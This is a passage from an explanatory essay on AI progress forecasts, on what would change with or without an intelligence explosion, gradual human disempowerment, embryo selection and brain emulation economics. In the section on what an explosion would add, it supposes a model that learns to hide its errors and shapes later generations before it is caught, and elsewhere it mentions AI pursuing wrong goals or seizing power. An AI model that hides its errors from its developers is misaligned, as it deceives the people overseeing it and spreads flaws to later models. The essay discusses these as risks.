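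In more recent surveys, the predicted date has stayed roughly the same over a decade instead of continuing to recede. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence, from a survey first published in 2014. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave 2042, though it polled different people.

Forecasts for particular tasks have recently erred the other way, by expecting progress to be too slow. In 2016 researchers expected full automation of AI research to take 80 years, longer than any other task they considered, according to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2017). Few people would now expect it to take that long. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Two years later, the experts in Murphy, Rosenberg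 and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

In late 2025, members of the same panel forecast how well AI would score on a set of very hard programming problems. Their median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 problems (33%) soon after the survey closed. With so few problems, luck may have helped, but the forecast was still far too low.

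Some recent forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project found that its early 2025 model had exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research. A person's forecast can also change within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel recalls thinking earlier that year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, then moving the date to 2030 or sooner after three months of new evidence.

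All these forecasts concern what AI can do and when, so they don't test how well anyone can predict whether automated research would accelerate without limit, stall or settle at a faster pace.

### The chain in December 2026

Nielsen's calculation looks different with current inputs. The version below uses the full automation of AI research by the end of 2036 instead of human-level AI within a century, because it is closer to the start of a self-improvement loop. The numbers are illustrative, and others could be defended.

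| | Sceptical | Middle | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all of AI research by the end of 2036 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| If so, an intelligence explosion follows | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| If so, it transforms the world | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of an explosion** | **4%** | **28%** | **71%** |
| **Chance of transformation by this route** | **1%** | **17%** | **64%** |

For automation, the sceptical estimate of 0.4 is consistent with the survey median of 2042 for machines that surpass people at everything, but high compared with the median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The confident estimate of 0.95 is close to the view of Mowshowitz, who writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he would be surprised if nothing like an automated AI researcher existed by the end of 2028,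 if nobody slows down.

The low estimate of the chance that an explosion follows is 10%, the surveys' figure for vastly superior AI within two years. The high estimate is consistent with Kokotajlo's confidence. The middle estimate is slightly below 50% because, although the estimated returns to research are probably above 1, nobody knows whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel that advantage. For transformation, the low estimate of 0.3 reflects the superforecasters' doubts about the physical world, and the high estimate of 0.9 is Nielsen's upper limit.

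Most of the spread in the estimates comes from uncertainty about whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. If the chance of automation is held at 0.7, raising the chance that it leads to an explosion from 0.1 to 0.75 raises the overall chance of an explosion from 7% to 53%. Evidence about this second step could arrive fairly soon. If progress at Anthropic doubled in speed again while its computing power grew no faster than before, 0.1 would be hard to defend. An estimate of 0.75 would be hard to defend if AI took over most of the research and progress stayed at about twice its old pace.

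## What AI would change if no explosion follows

The middle estimate above gives a 28% chance of an intelligence explosion, which leaves a 72% chance that none happens. Vinge (2007) imagined that future in a public talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he described a scenario in which programmers never learn to use the growing power of computers. Huge software projects fail, demand for better chips disappears, and chipmakers stop rushing to improve them. By 2040, there has still been no singularity.

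Software has worked far better than in Vinge's scenario of a future without a singularity, so a halt in AI progress now would leave a very different world from the one he described. His longer-term scenarios have aged better because they depend little on AI. They were a nuclear war, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age. As safeguards, he proposed self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth and research into longer, healthier lives, since people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to plan that far ahead.

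How much AI itself would change depends on where its progress stops, or how fast it continues.

### If AI stopped improving in December 2026

Mathematics would keep changing quickly even if nobody built a better model than those of December 2026 and people only found more uses for them. Naam, who doubts that an explosion is near, thinks AI is already becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of the subject, where a computer can check every answer and generate unlimited practice. OpenAI's AI has settled the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians could use the same models on thousands of other open problems. Many of the results would have little effect outside mathematics, at least at first. For example, engineers were using the Navier–Stokes equations to design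 aircraft long before anyone settled the problem.

In medicine, AI's measured skill is well ahead of its use. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports the results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

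UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such difficult cases in hospitals. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the difficult cases right. Most of the skill therefore came from a general model that anyone could already use. Hospitals could benefit without better AI, but they would need evidence that the results hold for real patients. Microsoft plans to test the system alongside ordinary treatment at a Boston hospital.

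A tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why such tests matter. It had looked accurate in the seller's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who reported that AI already saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. A scientist who put seven hours of a 40-hour week back into the same work would get about a fifth more done. But about 41% of those surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk, so testing may be becoming the bottleneck.

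Records of what scientists ask AI to do show the same pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers used Claude mainly to analyse data and write. They used it little for generating ideas and collecting data, which they rated as most important, and hardly at all for most physical tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In industry, 54% of 300 leaders surveyed saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living cells, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

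Wider use of AI could still bring a large gain in some fields. PyTorchKR reports that in Anthropic's economic model, the AI of 2026 could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. This is a scenario built on assumptions, and the doubling would happen only once.

More scientific output also doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they were all scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* describes a survey of social scientists, 70% of whom were more hopeful about their own productivity than about AI's effect on social science as a whole. One possible reason is that a surge in papers could overwhelm reviewers.

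In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The methods were familiar, but AI made them faster and cheaper, and the centre thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. If AI stopped improving, attackers would keep the open models they had already downloaded, but defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Defenders would have a better chance of catching up than they have now, when a stronger model arrives every few months.

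AI's effect on jobs has been small so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled.

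Goldman's two figures together do not measure AI's net effect on employment, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and nobody counts the people companies would have hired if AI had not done the work. The balance could also reverse if AI stopped improving. Employers would keep finding jobs that existing models can do, but AI companies would have less reason to build ever larger data centres, and the construction jobs would start to disappear.

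### If progress stayed steady

Noah Smith's "godlike" AI of 2040 requires only that progress continue. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, METR's older and slower estimate, they would reach about 3,700 hours by the end of 2030, or roughly two years of one person's full-time work.

As Naam argues, real research is messier than METR's tests. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the company's shortest research tasks without human help, and those tasks take a person less than 15 minutes. If AI did not speed up its own development, steady progress would also depend on companies continuing to add chips and researchers.

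Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by its capabilities. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and with people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit them. In their view, finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis, because institutions can change.

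Suppose, for example, that finding a new drug takes five years and testing it on people takes seven. AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven. Even much more intelligent AI would save no further time unless somebody changed how the testing works. If regulators and companies found a safe way to halve the testing time, perhaps by replacing some trials with computer simulations, the total would fall to three and a half years.

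Even if AI could not speed up human trials, it could help more of them succeed by choosing better drug candidates. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so the same number of trials could produce up to ten times as many successful drugs.

Institutions also slow some users of AI more than others. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal gang needs no approval. Harmful uses could therefore spread sooner than beneficial ones, as may already be happening with cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want societies to become better at withstanding harm instead of relying only on making the models safe.

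Their case is strongest where AI has to deal with patients, laboratories or the law. It is weaker for work done entirely on computers, such as programming, where companies have changed their methods within a year or two. But they think AI remains poor at open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models to see whether the weakness lasts.

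### If AI matched human experts and went no further

Suppose AI learned to do every kind of mental work as well as a good human expert, but no better. Copying such minds and running them faster could still produce much of the effect of superintelligence, as Nielsen accepted.

Educating a million experts for twenty years each takes 20 million years of study, and educating the next million takes just as much. A developer trains an AI model once, over a few months, and each additional copy needs only a computer to run on. Because the copies would not need to sleep, each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times the 1,750 or so that a full-time worker puts in.

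| A million copies of one model | Equivalent number of full-time people |
|---|---|
| Human speed, office hours only | 1 million |
| Human speed, day and night | 5 million |
| Ten times human speed, day and night | 50 million |

Fifty million experts would be more than a quarter the size of the American workforce. The copies could work day and night without extra computers, because the machines would otherwise stand idle. Running them ten times as fast would take about ten times the computing power, so the supply of chips would determine how quickly this workforce could grow.

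PyTorchKR reports that in Anthropic's model, research output in statistics and computer science could rise as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every step except the physical ones, compared with about twofold at AI's present abilities. Fields that depend on laboratory experiments would presumably gain less. The effect on total economic output would depend on the jobs that AI still could not do, including most physical ones.

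A million copies would also share blind spots. If two doctors each miss 17% of difficult cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss the same case only about 3% of the time. Two copies of a model that misses 17% might both miss nearly all of the same cases, so a second copy's opinion would add very little. Hospitals could reduce the problem by using models from different developers, as long as the developers had not trained them on much the same data.

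Copying would also speed up learning. If one copy found a better way to treat a disease, its developer could pass the method to all the others overnight, whereas doctors have to learn it one at a time. Naam notes that today's models struggle to learn reliably from experience, so developers would have to solve that problem before AI could match experts at everything.

### Whether people would gradually lose influence

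If copies of an AI could do most jobs for less than a person's wage, employers would have little reason to hire people. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could then lose control of its future without an explosion or any AI trying to seize power. They called this "gradual disempowerment".

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplied the labour, wrote most of what people read and watched, and ran much of the state, each of these systems could gradually become less responsive to what people want. The losses would also reinforce one another. For example, people with less income would have less political influence to protect the income they still had.

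*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes the economic step, arguing that people would stop earning wages but would still own the companies and machines, so all the income would go to human owners. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it. People would also decide which films and books succeeded, because they would still be paying for them. The critique concludes that power would probably become concentrated among a small number of people. It guesses that everyone losing power to well-controlled AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

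For most people, it could make little difference whether the economy's income goes to humans or to AI systems. A family that lives on wages would lose its income if AI took over its work, even if every dollar still went to a human being. Taxing AI to support that family would require a government that still responds to ordinary citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that responsiveness to weaken. Ownership may not protect influence forever, either. Britain's landed aristocracy kept much of its land through the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to factory owners.

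The critique is more convincing about the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies. They would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether it was happening. Only very fierce competition would make all of them hand over power anyway.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, and thinks their resistance could slow, reverse or redirect the process. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends. But he does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed, and workers whose labor nobody needs would lose the strike as a means of resisting.

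Jedlička also proposes that expecting a technological singularity could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". He compares it to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, governments that expected a rival to reach superintelligence first might attack its data centres, causing some of the worst effects of an explosion even if one was impossible.

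### What an explosion would add

An explosion would mainly leave people less time to adapt. Laws, school courses and drug trials take years, and they would not get faster just because AI research did. If progress became ten times as fast and stayed that way, a student would see forty years of progress at the old pace during a four-year university degree.

| | Ordinary pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
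|---|---|---|---|
| Progress during a four-year degree | 4 years | 8 years | 40 years |
| Progress during seven years of drug trials | 7 years | 14 years | 70 years |
| Advantage from reaching the faster pace six months early | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

In the last row, one developer speeds up six months before its nearest rival does. At ten times the old pace, the leader would make five years' worth of progress in those six months. ChinaTalk estimates the American lead over China at about six months, so an explosion could make even that modest lead decisive. With steady progress, the leader would be only six months ahead, and rivals could keep copying its methods. If highly capable models stayed as widely available as Kapoor and colleagues expect, no developer could get far ahead. But during an explosion, a company might keep its best models for its own research.

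Mistakes would also become harder to correct. Suppose a company needs six months to discover that a model has learned to hide its errors. By then, the model will have had time to influence two successors if each generation of AI takes three months, but 26 if each takes a week. Each successor will have been built with help from a flawed predecessor. To return to an older model, the company would have to work out which generation was the last sound one and, in the weekly case, give up 26 generations of progress, perhaps while a rival kept going.

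## What enhanced people and emulated minds would change without an explosion

Biological enhancement would change a country far more slowly than AI would. About 2.5% of American babies come from IVF. If all their parents chose embryos for intelligence, and this raised the children's IQs by 5 points, the average for all babies born that year would rise by about 0.1 points. IQ scores rose by that much about every five months when they were gaining three points a decade. The average for the workforce would rise more slowly still, since each year's births replace only a small part of it. A drug that raised adult intelligence could affect the whole workforce at once, but nobody has found one.

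### More people at the top

A small rise in a group's average has a much larger effect on the number of very high scores. If IQ follows a bell curve, the effects are:

| IQ above | Normal share | If the whole group gains 5 points | If it gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 2.1 times as many | 4 times |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 2.8 times | 7.3 times |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 3.9 times | 14 times |

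The last row is the least reliable, because tests measure extreme ability poorly and real scores don't follow the curve exactly.

If only IVF babies gain, the effect on the country is small. Of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year, about 4,900 would normally grow up to have an IQ above 145. If each of the 90,000 IVF babies gained 5 points, that number would rise by about 220. But if those babies would have averaged 110 without selection, because their parents were unusually intelligent, the same gain would add nearly 1,200. The increase in people with an IQ above 145 therefore depends heavily on which families use selection.

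It is harder to establish whether more such people would make more discoveries. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed thousands of Americans who did exceptionally well on a university entrance exam at about age 13. In 2014 the psychologists David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 of them, all in the top 1% for mathematics and by then around 50. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, and about 4% had tenure at a major research university. Even within the top 1%, those with the highest scores at 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than those with the lowest, so extra ability apparently still matters at that level.

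These studies are observational, though, and many high scorers also had educated parents and good schools. A university doesn't create more tenured posts just because more people could fill them. Tests are also poor at picking out the few people who make great discoveries. Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 high-IQ Californian children in 1921, and none of them won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whose scores were too low for his study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

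Many talented people never get the chance to invent anything. The economists Alexander Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2019 that children from the richest 1% of American families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Differences in early mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap. The economists calculated that the country would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. Better opportunities could therefore do more for invention than a 5-point gain, and would not require waiting for a new generation.

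Research also speeds up by less than the increase in researchers. In Jones's model with λ at 0.4, 2.8 times as many researchers would make research about 1.5 times as fast. Shulman and Bostrom expect larger effects if families repeat the selection over several generations.

### Unequal access

Those gains would probably start among the rich. City News Service's *Super babies?* (2026) puts the price of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, and estimates that several hundred children had been born this way by 2025. Even at the lowest price, offering it for every American birth would cost $180 billion a year.

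Even if embryo selection were free, some groups would use it more than others. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, surveyed 6,823 Americans and told them to assume that the service cost nothing. Graduates still put their chance of using it at 48% on average, compared with 40% for everyone else. Families without European ancestry would also benefit less from the service.

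The advantage could grow from one generation to the next. If both parents had gained 5 points through selection, their children would inherit the gain on average, and selecting again could add roughly 5 more. Someone with an unselected partner would pass on only half the gain. Meyer and colleagues compare this to inherited wealth and warn that the two inequalities could reinforce each other. But a gap of several points between groups would take decades to appear, giving governments time to pay for wider access or restrict the practice.

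### Disabled people

If a group's average IQ rose by 5 points, the bell curve implies that the number of people scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would fall by more than half. The true fall would be smaller, because severe intellectual disability often comes from a single mutation, an extra chromosome or an injury, and polygenic selection would prevent few of those cases.

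People with low scores could become worse off even if nobody treated them unkindly. If schools and employers adapted to a higher average, tasks that these people can manage now might become too difficult. If there were fewer of them, they might each get more help, or they might lose political influence and get less.

Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, also expects that parents who select for desirable traits might come to stigmatize people without them. The disability scholar Adrienne Asch made a related objection to earlier prenatal tests, arguing that choosing against a disability reduces a whole future person to one trait. Defenders of selection answer that parents can want to spare a child a difficulty without despising people who have it, just as women take folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida. The comparison is imperfect because folic acid protects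 a particular child, while selection replaces one possible child with another.

### Choice and social pressure

Most Americans are less hostile to selection than its critics might expect. Meyer and colleagues asked each person about one of three services. Each service would raise a child's chance of attending one of the country's top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%:

| Service | No moral objection | Average stated chance of using it |
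|---|---|---|
| Course for a college entrance exam | 76% | 69% |
| Embryo selection | 58% | 43% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% |

The survey asked people to imagine that they were already using IVF and that the service was safe, so it is weak evidence of how many would start IVF for this purpose. In a 2023 survey by Harvard Medical School, 30% said they would consider starting IVF for it. If 30% of births gained 5 points, the average across all births nationwide would rise by 1.5 points instead of 0.1.

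Parents might also choose selection because others do. Meyer and colleagues told some people that 90% of parents used it and others that only 10% did. The first group put their own chance of using it 5 points higher. This modest effect came from a single sentence in a questionnaire, and it could be larger for real parents, who would see their neighbours' children competing with their own. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that screening companies already put this kind of pressure on parents.

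Part of the advantage those parents would be paying for disappears if every family pays for it. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, has suggested that people would want a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. MIT has a fixed number of places, so the test could not triple every child's chance if every family used it. Better health or a real gain in ability would still be worth having, but families might spend a great deal just to keep their children from falling behind others.

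Approval also depends on how researchers ask. In the Harvard survey, 72% approved of polygenic screening in general, but only 36% approved of using it to select for behavioural traits, which included intelligence. A smaller group read a list of possible harms before answering, and their general approval was 28 percentage points lower than that of people who saw the list at the end. Opinion also varies between countries. About 55% of the Muslim students surveyed for *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* opposed polygenic screening, and 20.5% supported it.

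What people say about testing may not predict what they would do with the results. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, asked half of their 1,467 American participants whether they would test embryos, and had the other half choose between pairs of embryos. According to the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, 79% would test for heart disease and 65% for low IQ. But a raised risk of heart disease made people 40 percentage points less likely to choose an embryo, and a raised risk of low IQ made them 32 points less likely. For poor vision, a medical condition, the drop was only 19 points. The choices were hypothetical, and the survey presented predictions of IQ as clearly as predictions of disease, which real polygenic scores do not justify. The results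 still suggest that parents who receive IQ predictions along with an embryo's medical results would often use them.

Parents' expectations could also harm the child. Ishii points out that parents who put too much faith in a score may neglect the teaching and encouragement the child still needs, while others may push a reluctant teenager to pursue the predicted talent. In the Harvard survey, 92% of respondents were at least slightly concerned about false expectations.

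### The law

Most rich countries already restrict the practice. Ishii reviewed the rules in ten countries where IVF is common:

| Country | Polygenic embryo selection |
|---|---|
| United States | Allowed |
| Russia | Perhaps allowed for disease |
| China, Japan, Spain, France, Germany, Italy, Australia | Probably not permitted |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful |

"Probably" reflects Ishii's interpretation of laws that mostly limit embryo testing to serious inherited conditions and do not mention polygenic scores. Singapore does not permit screening embryos with polygenic scores either, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*. Embryo editing is more widely restricted, and Meyer and colleagues cite a count of about 70 countries that do not permit it.

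National bans are hard to enforce when a company abroad can score the embryos. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples had obtained their embryos' genetic data from a clinic and sent it to an American company for ranking.

Laws can also change quickly once a technology works. Meyer and colleagues recall that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, while over 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. Selection for intelligence may not gain acceptance as quickly. A healthy baby was immediate proof that IVF worked, but it takes years to find out whether a child selected for intelligence is unusually intelligent, and even then nobody can know how a sibling from another embryo would have turned out.

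### If brain emulation only partly succeeds

Researchers may learn to emulate parts of a human brain, or the whole brain of a small animal, long before they can copy a person. Doctors could then test a treatment on a model before trying it on a patient. French researchers have built rough models of epilepsy patients' brains from medical scans to help surgeons find where seizures begin. Those models represent the brain region by region. An emulation of individual neurons might also show why a drug stops one patient's seizures but not another's.

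A model of a small circuit might also guide an implant. In 2018 researchers from Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California studied a few epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. They fitted a mathematical model to the patterns of activity that accompanied each patient's successful memories. When the electrodes reproduced those patterns, the patients did about a third better on memory tests. The result is promising for people with damaged memories, but it does not show that a healthy person would benefit.

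Emulated animals could replace many living ones in experiments. A laboratory could copy one emulated mouse 10,000 times and give each copy a different simulated drug. But if emulations can feel pain, a painful experiment could hurt 10,000 mice instead of one. In a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation, Sandberg proposed that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. They could use virtual painkillers or leave out the circuits that produce pain. These precautions would interfere little with most experiments, so even people who doubt that software can suffer might accept them. Sandberg's rule would restrict research on pain itself much more, because those circuits are the subject of the experiment.

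### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Complete success would create workers whom employers could copy like AI, but who would have human memories and personalities. Hanson worked out the economic consequences in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation). He assumed that cheap emulations would arrive before other forms of human-level AI, that engineers could not improve the copied minds very much, and that governments would leave markets fairly free. His argument about wages is:

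1. An emulation needs computers, power, cooling and space, which together cost a certain amount per year.
2. As long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy.
3. The copies compete for work, which pushes wages down.
4. Copying stops being profitable when the wage has fallen to the cost of running a copy.
5. As computers become cheaper, that cost falls and wages fall with it.

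Suppose a million emulated accountants each earn $100,000 a year and cost $20,000 a year to run, and each doubling of their number cuts the wage by a quarter. Employers would keep making copies until the wage fell to $20,000, at about 48 million accountants. If running costs then halved, employers would make more copies until about 257 million accountants earned $10,000 each. Human accountants would have to accept the same pay, and few could live on it in a rich country.

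Thomas Malthus described a similar process in 1798, in which population grows until wages barely keep people alive. Among humans it takes generations, and it stopped where people chose to have fewer children. Among emulations, refusing to be copied would do little to stop it, because if only one excellent accountant in a thousand agreed, copies of that person could fill every vacancy. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, selected for productivity and willingness to work long hours.

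The emulations could live on such wages because simulated food and housing would cost almost nothing, but they would spend most of their waking time working. People would have to live on investments, charity or public support. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month. If investments grew as fast, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year, but people without savings would have nothing to invest.

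The economist Bryan Caplan objected that owners would copy the most docile people and treat them as slaves. Hanson replied that free workers tend to be more productive in complex jobs. That is only partly reassuring, because owners could try many kinds of worker and keep copying whichever made the most money, even if that worker never asked for freedom.

A minimum wage for emulations, or a limit on copying them, could also block the argument's second step by keeping their pay above the cost of running them. But the law would have to apply wherever suitable computers existed, or employers would run the copies elsewhere. Hanson also expects people to keep their property because emulations would depend on the same legal system. That could plausibly last for a while, but an emulated majority might eventually vote to tax human owners heavily.

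The assumption that emulations come first now looks doubtful, since most forecasts put human-level AI well before human emulation. The wage argument does not depend on the order, because any worker that employers can copy cheaply would push wages towards the cost of a copy, as long as the copy could do the job as well as a person.

### Explosive growth without superintelligence

An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,096-fold in a year, far more than the 30% annual growth that economists call explosive. Yet no mind in it would need to be smarter than the smartest people alive today.

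Whether Hanson's scenario is a singularity depends on the definition. It fits the idea of accelerating change but conflicts with Vinge's event horizon, because Hanson uses ordinary economics and psychology to predict emulations' working hours, cities and politics. It also contains no superintelligence, so it is closer to what Ord calls a labour explosion.

The distinction would mean little to someone whose wage disappeared within a few months, but it could matter a great deal for what came next. Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two by the calendar. He thinks a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a person, so it would experience more than a thousand years in that time. That might be long enough for emulations to design something more intelligent than themselves.

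His estimate of the growth rate is much less certain than his argument about wages. He bases it partly on the pace of the two earlier economic transitions, and factories or mines might not keep up with the emulations. Wages could still fall to the cost of a copy even if the economy grew by only 10% a year.

### Identity, consent and deletion

Current scanning methods would destroy the original brain, so anyone considering emulation would have to decide whether they expected to survive it. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that they would die and leave behind a copy. If a scanner left the original brain unharmed, the person would still be lying on the table, and few people would say that they had moved into the computer. It is hard to see why destroying the brain would change that.

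Michael Cerullo argues that a person's identity can branch, so that both the scanned person and the emulation continue the earlier person. Derek Parfit thought identity mattered less than whether someone's memories, character and plans continued. No experiment could settle the dispute, because the emulation would remember falling asleep and waking up whichever view was right. Courts would still have to decide who owned the dead person's house and whether the emulation was married.

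A person could consent to being scanned, but the copies would have to live with the consequences. That agreement might commit a million later minds to work that none of them could leave. Even if the law gave every copy the right to stop, an employer could save an emulation when it was most enthusiastic and restart that version whenever a copy changed its mind. Someone who stole the file could run it in secret.

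Deleting an emulation would differ somewhat from a human death. Human death ends all experience and destroys every memory at once, but Sandberg points out that an emulation could suffer one loss without the other. Its operator could pause it without erasing anything, or erase it and restore an earlier version that lacked only the latest memories. Suppose an emulation makes a copy in the morning to answer letters, and the copy is deleted that evening. Hanson thinks many emulations would regard this as forgetting a day's work. After ten years, though, the copy would have friends and memories of its own, and deleting it would look much more like killing someone. Operators could instead keep old copies running slowly. At a thousandth of the usual speed, an emulation would need roughly a thousandth of the computing power.

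### Votes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom consider what would happen to democracy if minds could be copied as fast as software. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and gives each emulation a vote. If every emulation could copy itself in 11 hours, one emulated candidate and its copies could outnumber the human voters after 24 doublings, or 11 days, given enough computers.

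A country could prevent this by giving all copies of one person a single shared vote, but that would leave a million individuals with almost no say in the laws they lived under. It could instead limit copying, or make new copies wait 18 years to vote. It would have to measure the wait in calendar time, because an emulation running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience 18 years in less than a week.

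Welfare payments pose a similar difficulty. If every new emulation had a right to a basic income, anyone who kept creating them could impose unlimited costs on everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that some digital minds might get far more happiness than people from the same resources. A government that tried only to maximize total happiness might then give those minds nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom look for arrangements that would let digital minds do very well while people kept enough to live well too.

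### Whether an emulation would have a mind

All these rights make sense only if emulations have interests, which normally means that they can feel something. Chalmers argues that they can, using a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. Your behaviour never changes, so you keep insisting that you see bright colours and feel pain. If your experience faded along the way, you would be badly wrong about your own mind while reasoning normally. Chalmers finds that implausible and concludes that the fully artificial brain would be conscious.

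Some sceptics reject the step from chips to software. John Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason. It links consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, and a conventional computer lacks the brain's pattern even when it runs a perfect simulation of a brain. On this theory, hardware built like a brain might be conscious, but an emulation in an ordinary data centre would not be. Other sceptics think feeling depends on living cells and their struggle to stay alive.

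Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because a faithful copy of someone who believed they were conscious would say yes with or without any experience. For the same reason, sceptics cannot point to a test that emulations fail.

Misjudging whether emulations are conscious would be serious either way. If the law treats them as tools but they can suffer, their owners could legally mistreat billions of them. Human beings might also give up land, money and votes to machines with no interests to protect, if the law treats emulations as people and they feel nothing. Bostrom has warned of a wealthy future in which nobody is conscious, like a Disneyland without children. Sandberg's cautious rule works well for preventing cruelty in a laboratory, where virtual painkillers are easy to provide. It is a much weaker argument for giving emulations the vote, because people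 could lose control of their government.
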